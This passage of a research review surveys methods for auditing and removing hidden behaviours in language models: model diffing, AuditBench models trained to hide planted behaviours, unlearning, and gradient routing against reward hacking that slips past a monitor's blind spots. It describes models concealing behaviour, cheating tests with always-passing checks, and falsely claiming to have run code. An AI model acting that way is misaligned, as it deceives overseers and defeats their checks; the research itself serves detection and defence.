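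Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an agent, a language model that could form hypotheses and test them by sending prompts to both versions of the model. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six hid a secret word in a guessing game and one expressed a liking for cats. With the readings and five prompts, the agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, with 50 prompts. Finer details were harder to recover, and the agent with the readings scored at least 4 out of 5 on them for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the chat-only agent.

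The trace was also readable in a harder comparison. A chat model differs in many ways from the raw text predictor it began as, because developers have trained it to hold conversations. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw predictors, the agent still did about as well on the ten false-fact models they tested. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace of its own, and the average mostly reflected the narrow training that came last.

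### Why the trace is there, and how to weaken it

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning document is about cake, so a constant bias towards cake can lower the model's loss. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary web text it lowered the loss in two of them, as we would expect if the bias made the models worse at predicting other text. In the third, replacing almost any direction did some harm, so the test on ordinary text was inconclusive.

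If this explanation is right, unrelated text should weaken the trace. Suppose constant readiness lowers the loss by *a* on a cake document and raises it by *b* on any other text. With *r* unrelated texts for each cake document, constant readiness lowers the total loss only if *a* is greater than *rb*. A model that activates its cake features only when the text is about baking lowers the loss on cake documents without raising it on other text, whatever *r* is. Training on even a little unrelated text therefore favours the conditional version.

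An early hint came from *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025). Models that Slocum had trained on false facts kept mentioning those facts in only loosely related conversations, which made the models too easy to audit. When he mixed generic text into the training data, the new models still treated the facts as true, but the facts seemed less prominent.

Minder and colleagues measured the effect by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding one passage for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2, the threshold for identifying the broad aim, in any setting.

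However, mixing sometimes weakened the behaviour too. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at one part in ten, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of the behaviour. We can't conclude much about hiding from a weaker trace when the behaviour is also weaker, because there is less to find.

### Holding the behaviour constant

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed this problem by matching the strength of the behaviour. They planted three harmless habits in two models with about a billion parameters each: stating false facts about cake baking, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

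They planted each habit in seven ways. Three kinds of fine-tuning, each with and without unrelated data, account for six:

- **Demonstrations** are conversations in which the model shows the habit, and it learns to imitate them.
- **Synthetic documents** are texts such as news articles that convey the habit indirectly.
- **Preference pairs** consist of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

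The seventh way, *integrated* training, comes closest to a model learning a behaviour alongside its other tasks. The developers of OLMo, one of the models, published their whole training recipe, so the researchers could rerun the stage in which the model learned from preference pairs. They altered a subset of the data to contain the habit, and the model learned to mention submarines while it was learning to be a good assistant.

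For each habit, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until nearly all the versions showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. On prompts unrelated to the habit, the 61 resulting models showed it only 0.14 per cent of the time on average. The main detector was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain words about another model's activations. A separate investigator, also a language model, had to work out the habit from the oracle's answers.

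Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect on the investigator's accuracy when strength was held equal. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

The integrated version was usually among the hardest to detect. It ranked last or second to last in detectability with both the oracle and steering, for every habit and in both base models. One exception came from the logit lens, a simpler tool that converts activations directly into the words they favour, which detected the Italian-food habit better in the integrated version than in some of the others.

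Integrated training may hide a habit simply because of which models are compared. By default, the researchers compared each model with its ancestor. For an integrated model, that comparison presumably covers everything else it learned in the same stage, so the habit is a small part of a large difference. In the earlier study, the narrow training came last, and its effects still stood out from those of all the chat training. The order and narrowness of the training may therefore matter more than the total amount a model has learned.

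The habits were even harder to find after distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate answers written by a "teacher" that already has the habit. Szablewski and colleagues always gave the student a different architecture from its teacher's. At matched strength, accuracy with the oracle averaged 16.3 per cent for students, against 41.1 per cent for models trained directly. When the teacher had learned from preference pairs, accuracy on the student was only 5.6 per cent.

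One explanation they offer is that the original training data has an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace. A student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary-looking answers, so it picks up the habit without the style. Their test with new data suggests that the choice of training data does matter. When they planted the submarine habit again using synthetic examples, the new models were generally harder to read than the originals, although they mentioned submarines just as often. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake-baking habit.

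### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used models of similar size for their mixing experiments, so size is an unlikely explanation. They differ in most other respects.

| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Synthetic documents | Documents, demonstrations and preference pairs |
| Strength of behaviour | Measured, but free to vary | Matched across versions |
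| Main detector | Average activation difference, as words and steering | Activation oracle |
| Unrelated data | Web text | Web text for documents, chat data for the rest |
| Unrelated data per part of target data | 0.1 to 2 parts | 1 part |

Differences in the behaviour's strength could explain some of the conflict, but probably not all of it, because in two of the three models in the earlier study, the trace faded while most of the behaviour remained. Matching the strength may also restore the trace, since if mixing weakens the behaviour, the researchers have to train harder on it to compensate. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer target documents weakened both the behaviour and the trace.

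The choice of detector probably matters more. An average difference picks up whatever a model adds to every text, and mixing in unrelated data should suppress that. An oracle might pick up subtler patterns that mixing doesn't affect. The logit-lens results fit this explanation, since the logit lens is closer to the tool used in the earlier study. Many of its readings were too weak to use, but among the rest, mixed versions tended to be harder to read.

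The training objective could also matter, because training on documents about one topic encourages constant readiness more than training on preference pairs does. Among the distilled students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from demonstrations but raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents. The unrelated data may also have affected the results. Szablewski and colleagues later discovered that their chat data contained many duplicates, so the models probably saw the same unrelated examples repeatedly.

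To separate these explanations, someone would have to apply both detectors to the same models and change one factor at a time. For now, we can conclude only that dilution can weaken one kind of trace, not that it reliably hides a behaviour.

### A trace in the output scores

When one tool finds nothing, another may still find the behaviour. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token, without using activations. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. A thousand texts, with 30 positions from each, are usually enough.

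These scores contain information that the models' answers rarely reveal. Raising a token's score by 3 makes it about 20 times as likely relative to tokens whose scores haven't changed. If "cake" had a one-in-a-million chance of being the next word, it would still appear only about once in 50,000 tries after that increase. Someone reading the answers would almost never see it, but the increase would be easy to see in the scores.

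Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on the false cake-baking facts, with zero to two parts web text mixed in per part of target data. At every ratio, the output scores yielded more relevant words than the activation differences did, and an agent given those words made better guesses. Mixing had therefore made the behaviour hard to detect from activation differences, but it was still detectable from the output scores. However, the evidence comes from one behaviour in one small model, and the researchers compared their method with the logit-lens version of the activation method, which is weaker than the version that inserts differences into a prompt.

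A model can learn several things during fine-tuning, and a single list of words would mix them. The same study therefore grouped words whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and computer code, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. Another group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the training documents. An investigator who didn't know about the headings might waste time on that group.

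A larger test used a model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to act on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide this. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that they favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Without using the list of claims, the method found words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". On multilingual texts, it found colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. However, matching "chocolate" to a claim on a known list is easier than working out the claim from the word alone.

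Investigators who can see only a model's answers have less evidence. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Both methods it tested detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, but neither detected that another had learned to assume its user was a woman, because none of that model's answers to those prompts revealed the assumption. Instead, the methods correctly reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers and occasional repetition, which showed that the model had changed but not what it had learned.

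More elaborate tools can also create false differences. When researchers compare two models with a crosscoder, they treat a feature as new if its vector is long in one model and short in the other. Shi and colleagues describe a toy test with known shared features. A pattern seemed to distinguish the new features when the crosscoder had 1,024 entries for 700 true features. The pattern disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 true features, which suggests that the crosscoder's training created it.

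### Auditing models that don't confess

A model that admits its hidden behaviour when asked makes a poor test. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 larger models, each with 70 billion parameters, that rarely do so. The models cover 14 behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through demonstrations and through synthetic documents. They then trained each version not to reveal the behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger method separately, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

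An agent questioned each model using one extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which was trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which was trained on demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training.

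The form of the training may not explain the whole gap between documents and demonstrations. The documents describe the behaviour in words, so the model has practised writing those words. The demonstrations also came with an equal number of ordinary conversations, which may have diluted their effect.

The best tool used only the text the model produced. A helper model wrote many opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. This raised the success rate across all 56 models from 35.5 per cent, with chat alone, to 58 per cent. It worked best on the models trained on documents, presumably because plain text resembles what they learned from. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

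Tools that read activations helped with the easiest group, where they raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One reason is that the agent can fail to use the evidence a tool provides. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder correctly found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed that the model was cheating.

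A low score in AuditBench can therefore mean either that the model's activations gave no sign of the behaviour or that the agent misread the signs. Only the first would be evidence that the behaviour is hidden inside the model. The behaviours also come from deliberate fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely.

### Building a better test

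In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that a useful test model should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities and write much as the original model does. They re-examined 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study and found that those with better general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some of the models may therefore have been hard to read because training had damaged them, rather than because it had hidden the behaviour well.

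This relationship doesn't always hold. The same researchers planted three medical biases in a model with 8 billion parameters, including a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. A tool similar to the logit lens found more evidence of that bias in versions that had kept more medical knowledge, but less evidence of a bias about women in versions that had kept more of their conversational ability. These correlations don't establish that damage to a model's abilities affects detection.

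Wang and colleagues recommend preference pairs over demonstrations, because they preserve more of the model's abilities. They also recommend moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights.

In a model biased about patients' age, the bias stayed at about the same strength down to *q* = 0.8, while the model's medical accuracy began to recover. At *q* = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak for a useful test.

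Their third recommendation is not to mix in chat data by default. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as the behaviour can survive, but the medical models already had almost no readable trace to remove. This may be because their training included matched cases without the trigger, in which the model had to give the normal answer. Such cases would penalise a model for always being ready to produce the behaviour, just as unrelated text does. Adding chat data brought no benefit and left a new trace. With one mixture, the models wrote their reasoning as bullet lists in 11.1 per cent of cases, up from 1.5 per cent. Researchers should therefore check for a readable trace before mixing in other data.

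No training recipe can show how closely a planted behaviour resembles one that arises unplanned. Szablewski and colleagues used harmless habits in models that are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and their integrated training covered only one late stage. They expect behaviours that enter earlier to be harder to find, but they haven't tested this. Cloud and Slocum point out that narrow training is sometimes realistic, because companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data. A model scheming against its developers might also have its scheme constantly active, much like the cake facts.

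### When there is no earlier version

Model diffing requires a reference model, and a real auditor may not have one. A company can usually compare a new model with its own earlier versions, but outsiders may have access only to the final model. If a behaviour arose early in the original training, there may be no otherwise similar version without it. Szablewski and colleagues found that the oracle and the logit lens generally did better with a reference model, and that detection without one was often poor.

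Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test that can work without an earlier version. It resembles the old method of measuring how quickly a network relearns something it seems to have forgotten. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allows only a small random fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need fewer of them. The result is the ratio

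(behaviour score with a fraction of the weights) / (behaviour score with all of them).

The researchers applied this test to a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model with 35 billion parameters, sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't, although ordinary test prompts don't reveal this. With 5 per cent of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this false claim. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive earlier search had failed to find in the model. The test also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviour.

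A high ratio could also mean that any model can easily learn the behaviour, so the choice of comparisons is crucial. The opposite error occurred in a comparison of five planted models at 5 per cent of the weights. One of them had the planted behaviour of completing only part of a list of tasks, yet even that model struggled to learn the behaviour from the examples.

The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour, or something close to it, before testing for it. The auditor might get ideas from word lists based on output scores when a reference model is available, or from other auditing tools when it isn't. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

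## Removing a behaviour that shares parts with others

After finding an unwanted behaviour, an auditor still has to remove it, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning succeeds if the model no longer shows the behaviour, keeps its other abilities and doesn't regain the behaviour after brief retraining. The last condition guards against readout misalignment, in which a behaviour disappears from the outputs but its mechanism remains.

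These measures need a baseline. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "unlearning" should mean making a model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without a specified set of data. By that standard, the lowest score on the target isn't always the best, because a retrained model may still guess part of an answer. A model that refuses every question scores zero but may have forgotten nothing. The same baseline helps interpret relearning. A model that never saw the data will also learn it eventually, so the test should measure whether the treated model learns it faster.

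The baseline is hard to apply when no list of examples defines the target. Yoon and colleagues point out that a goal such as "forget harmful behaviour" depends on a policy about where to draw the line. Someone at the shop would have to decide whether generous but permitted refunds count as part of the problem.

### Skills built from other skills

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied removal in networks small enough to train hundreds of times. Their tasks use parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in a group are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stands for a simple task, to report the parity of its own group of four task bits. When all four control bits are on, the compound task is to report the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

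The answers to the simple tasks are enough to solve the compound task. If the four groups have parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, they add up to 3, which is odd, so the answer is 1. Learning the compound task directly is much harder, because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 bits does no better than chance.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and compound tasks together, and 27 learned the compound task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the compound task alone did. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one, probably because they could work out the group parities in the first layer and combine them in the second. But 19 networks with one hidden layer also succeeded, so the simple tasks must help in some other way too.

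An unwanted behaviour may likewise be learnable only because useful tasks have already taught the network the skills it requires. If so, a developer who removes only the final step leaves in place the skills that made the behaviour easy to learn, and the removal may not last. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and it is unclear how many real behaviours have this structure.

#### Keeping one compound skill and pruning another

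In a second experiment, the networks learned six simple tasks and two compound ones, each built from three of the simple tasks. Michaud and colleagues tried to keep the first compound skill and remove the second. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the first compound skill changed, and pruned the neurons that changed it least.

Accuracy on the wanted skill fell quickly. They then trained the pruned network on that skill for 1,000 steps, too few to learn it from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the mechanism had survived. Even the heaviest pruning the wanted skill could survive often left enough of the unwanted skill for it to partly recover too.

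The result depended on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Pruning for the first skill robustly removed the second with some seeds, but the two stayed entangled with others. Ordinary training does not push a network to put each skill in its own neurons, so chance associations in its starting weights may determine which neurons the skills share. A method that works on one trained network could therefore fail on another with the same design, data and accuracy.

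Michaud and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty called group lasso before pruning. The penalty takes the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights, then adds these values across neurons. Two neurons with values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while one neuron with a value of 1.41 gives a penalty of only 1.41, even though the total of squared weights is the same. The penalty therefore pushes a computation into fewer neurons and shrinks the rest towards zero. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted skill with this penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

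This method suits someone who wants a narrow model. Removing one behaviour from a general model is harder, because the penalty also shrinks whatever the extra training doesn't exercise. The developer would have to include every ability worth keeping in the extra training.

The same study pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, while trying to preserve its skill at predicting Python code. Removing neurons quickly raised the loss, but a little more training on Python repaired much of the damage. After moderate retraining, pruning neurons at random worked about as well as pruning those scored as least important for Python, so the scoring method evidently hadn't found a distinct set of "Python neurons". Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of pruning can remove a skill.

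Whether one behaviour can be removed without damaging others may depend on which parts are switched off. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that specific capabilities depend on small sets of attention heads, and that switching off these heads can remove a capability selectively. This is more encouraging than Li and Subramani's finding that circuits of heads and blocks are barely specific to their tasks.

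### Does safety have its own region?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can undo this. If refusal had its own region of the weights, a developer could protect that region while changing the rest. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that small regions of a model are critical to its safety.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions of weight change that affect only safety. For each of five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it. They then ranked directions by how much of this difference lay along each one. If safety has its own directions, we might expect to find them near the top of this ranking.

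They next fine-tuned the safe models on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and split each new weight change into the part along the top directions and the rest. They measured the "energy" of each part, which is the sum of its squared entries. For example, a change of (3, 4) has a part (3, 0) along the direction (1, 0), and that part holds 9/25, or 36 per cent, of the change's energy.

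The top directions held no more of the harmful change than of the useful one, and no more of either than random directions did. But keeping only the part of each change along the top directions had a larger effect than keeping a random part of equal energy. It improved maths more and made the harmful model more harmful. The difference was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, harmfulness in Llama 3.2 1B was 3.66 on a five-point scale, against 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. In a small Qwen model it was 1.90, between the two controls at 1.92 and 1.83.

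In a test closer to what a developer would want to do, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight change along the top directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but maths ability fell faster. They also compared the weight changes from useful, harmful and safety training, and the harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair. Harmful and helpful prompts produced activations in overlapping regions.

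Wei and colleagues' finding and this one can both be true. Suppose one small part of the shop's model determines whether the final output refuses or approves a refund. Damaging that part would stop refusals and might leave everything else intact, so it would count as a safety-critical region. Fine-tuning could still weaken refusals by changing that part's inputs, through directions that serve every task. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are evidence against protecting safety by filtering later weight changes along the top directions, but they don't show that every part of the model matters equally for safety.

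These results also don't rule out a better choice of directions, because the largest directions of a weight change aren't necessarily the most specific. In small networks, Saha and colleagues found separations that weren't visible in single units, but they used a search designed to separate two tasks.

The evidence for a safety region would also be stronger if different datasets led to the same one. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) tests this by finding a region with each of several datasets and measuring how much the regions overlap. It then removes the weights that general tasks also need and measures again. If little overlap remained, the "safety region" would depend largely on the examples used to find it.

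### Side effects of changing a finished model

Most unlearning methods train a finished model further, making it worse on the target while trying to preserve the rest. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, measured how this affects facts it was not meant to remove. They unlearned sets of entities, such as people and places, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then scored the models' answers about other entities from 0 to 1.

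The average score on the tested entities fell by 0.331 when the model's representations of them overlapped strongly with those of the removed entities, and by 0.052 when the researchers removed the same number of random entities. Entities with overlapping representations need not have related meanings, so a developer who checks only related topics could miss the damage. The comparison matched the number of entities removed but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so some of the difference may come from stronger forgetting.

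Repairing the damage from unlearning can partly undo the removal. In one test on general facts, unlearning lowered the Llama model's score from 0.84 to 0.50 on entities that weren't targeted for removal. A repair method designed to keep the target entities suppressed brought that score back to 0.80, but the score on the target entities also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59.

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to prevent such damage instead of repairing it. For every weight, they compare the gradient for making the model worse at the target with the gradient for keeping it good at everything else. They change the weight only if the two gradients have the same sign.

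Suppose the unlearning gradient on three weights is (2, −1, 3) and the retaining gradient is (1, 2, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so an ordinary unlearning step would damage the other abilities. Only the first weight has matching signs, so the mask zeroes the other two entries of the unlearning gradient, leaving (2, 0, 0). The dot product is now 2, so a small step improves the other abilities slightly while still harming the target. The method uses a running average of the retaining gradient to avoid relying on one batch of text.

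MUDMAN also keeps a copy of the model that it repeatedly retrains on the target. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning makes a mechanism dormant, so that gradients can no longer be used to locate it. Retraining the copy reactivates the mechanism so that unlearning can continue. In their early experiments, almost every method made the model worse at the target, but the model typically relearned it at once. With the mask, the copy and a fixed size for each unlearning step, MUDMAN beat an adapted version of an earlier method, TAR, by 40 per cent. They tested removing Python skill and biological knowledge from models with up to 1 billion parameters, and tried to recover the target only by fine-tuning.

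The mask can't separate tasks that share a computation. In the shop's shared network, one measure of how upset a customer is drives both urgency marking and forbidden refunds. Any change that makes this measure worse for refunds also makes it worse for urgency, so the two gradients would have opposite signs. The mask would then block the change, which would protect urgency marking but leave the forbidden refunds in place.

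#### Knowledge and tendencies

The refund problem also differs from Python or biology because the shop wants to remove a tendency from its model rather than any knowledge. The model should still be able to recall the refund policy and recognise anger.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, compared removing dangerous knowledge with removing a tendency to write abusive text, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To remove knowledge, they built on RMU, a common method that pushes a model's activations on the target texts towards a random direction. When they used their version of this method against abusive language, it reduced such language by only 2 to 3 per cent.

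They then trained a probe for abusive language at each of several layers. The probes' directions often differed greatly between layers, so no single direction described the tendency throughout the model. They used a new objective to push the activations on abusive text to be perpendicular to the probe's direction in nine layers at once. This reduced abusive output by 6 to 24 per cent, which is better but still leaves most of it.

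Atil and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of target need different methods. They also cite earlier work in which preference training made a model less abusive by teaching it to bypass the parts that promote abuse, which stayed largely in place. Their main score multiplies removal by retained ability and leaves out relearning. Removing a tendency may score badly on relearning, since a model that keeps all the relevant knowledge might need only a few examples to regain the tendency.

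### Separating tasks during training

Keeping a behaviour separate from the start may be easier than disentangling it later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which parts of a network each example can change. The whole network still processes the example, but during backpropagation the method multiplies the gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, so that some examples change only a chosen region. After training, the developer deletes that region to remove the behaviour.

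The researchers tested routing on a small model that learned to write children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to write stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data, and compared routing with filtering these stories out before training. When they had labelled every target story, the ability was hardest to restore by retraining if they had used filtering. When they had labelled only some, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 target stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

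Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering to "absorption". Training on labelled examples creates features in the removable region that also help with unlabelled examples of the same kind. The model therefore makes smaller errors on those unlabelled examples and is less likely to learn the same features elsewhere.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed only 20 virology-related words and word fragments to the region. Deleting the region raised the loss on biology texts by 1.69, but raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. After brief training on ordinary text and then on two biology examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for web text. The biology increase was almost as large when the researchers excluded the 20 routed items from the loss calculation, so the region had absorbed more than those items.

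#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target and sort the training data into three groups.

| Training example | Can change the reserved weights | Can change the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Yes | Yes |
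| Labelled as other material | No | Yes |

For examples labelled as other material, the method sets the reserved weights to zero while the model processes the text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them before they are deleted. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers. The new method calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights that the example should not change.

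Shilov and colleagues first removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. When 1 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model performed almost as poorly in Spanish as one trained with a filter that removed all the Spanish text. In English, it performed about as well as a model 80 per cent of the way through training with a filter that missed the same 1 per cent.

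They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the permanent weights. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, a leak of about 0.7 per cent. With a filter, every unlabelled token would count in full. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though these are all tiny by current standards.

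A more realistic test removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier supplied the labels, so biology facts in articles about medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. At any level of general ability, the model contained less biology knowledge than one trained without the biology articles, even when medicine, chemistry and environment articles were also left out of that model's training. The method made training on general material about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

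The clearest difference between selective gradient masking and methods that change a finished model was in relearning. After RMU, one of those methods, the model needed 50 steps of retraining to regain its normal level in biology. After selective gradient masking it needed 350, the same as after the stricter filter and slightly more than the 325 after the weaker one. By Yoon and colleagues' standard this is close to the best possible result, since the filtered models had been trained on little or no biology. Selective gradient masking doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing facts in a prompt.

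#### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else. This takes one training run instead of five runs on filtered data.

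Knowledge of a subject is measured by the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss, so a lower score is better for removed subjects. With labels on only half the data, the removed subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as filtering, and so did a simpler method that trains a general model first and then adds a small set of weights for each subject. For removing knowledge, routing seems most valuable when labels are missing.

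As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both GRAM and filtering left them further below normal on the removed subjects, while retained abilities stayed close to normal. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general language from any text, whereas larger ones learn more about specific subjects.

Even this method doesn't isolate subjects completely. In the four-subject experiment, specialist texts also changed the shared weights about half the time, because tighter isolation makes the model worse at a subject when that subject's module is on. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a target overlaps substantially with wanted abilities, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

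### Isolating what nobody has fully identified

Routing requires someone to label at least some examples of a behaviour before the model learns it. This is a serious problem for safety, because the most worrying behaviours may be those that nobody expects. The half-labelled experiments address only part of this problem, because the missing labels were chosen at random, whereas in practice a monitor is likely to miss a particular kind of bad behaviour every time.

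Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this harder case with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. An 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equalled a target value. It returned a solution and the code that checked it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by returning a check that always passed, by dropping the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor recognised only the first of these methods.

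When the model was penalised for every answer the monitor flagged, it stopped using the first trick but learned to drop the rule instead, in about 26 per cent of its attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged. Flagged attempts change only a removable set of added weights, while unflagged attempts change both this set and a permanent one. GRAFT also trains the permanent set alone on programming problems that offer no chance to cheat.

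During training, the model used the first trick in up to 38 per cent of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable weights, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they trained both sets of weights on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time.

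This answers the objection less well than it first seems to. The model was already earning rewards with the first trick, so it had little to gain from discovering the others, and they never became common. GRAFT prevented the unseen tricks from developing and didn't have to isolate them. Stronger evidence comes from a much smaller model trained on six toy tasks, in some of which it kept using undetected tricks throughout training. In one of the six, the model earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor detected all of them except "indeed". Across all six tasks, GRAFT left less cheating, including cheating the monitor couldn't detect, than any other method tested.

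Ward and colleagues aren't sure why. Absorption is one possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did, while both changed the other weights by similar amounts. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests.

The researchers also describe ways GRAFT can fail. The removable weights learn from detected cheating, but what they learn may not extend to undetected cheating, which then survives deletion. The model may cheat so consistently during training that it never practises the real task. It may also store useful skills in the removable weights and lose them when those weights are deleted. The researchers chose monitors with simple blind spots, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a monitor whose blind spots are subtler.

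Labels for some forms of a behaviour can therefore help remove related forms, at least in these experiments. They can't help with a behaviour that nobody suspects, such as forbidden refunds the shop never noticed, because nobody would have labelled examples to route to the removable weights.

The shop could still use routing after an audit. Once an investigator finds the refunds in one version of the model, the shop can label the letters that show them and isolate the behaviour when it trains the next version. This would require a new training run, and the relearning results so far come mostly from bodies of knowledge such as biology. Forbidden refunds need little knowledge beyond what the shop's model would have anyway, so even after a clean deletion, a few weeks of training on ratings from angry customers could teach it the habit again.

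## Monitoring a behaviour through shared activations

If the shop can't remove the forbidden refunds without harming other tasks, it can leave the mechanism in place and watch for the behaviour. A monitor would read the activations while the model answers each letter and pass suspicious replies to staff. For this to work, the behaviour's signal has to stand out from the model's other activity.

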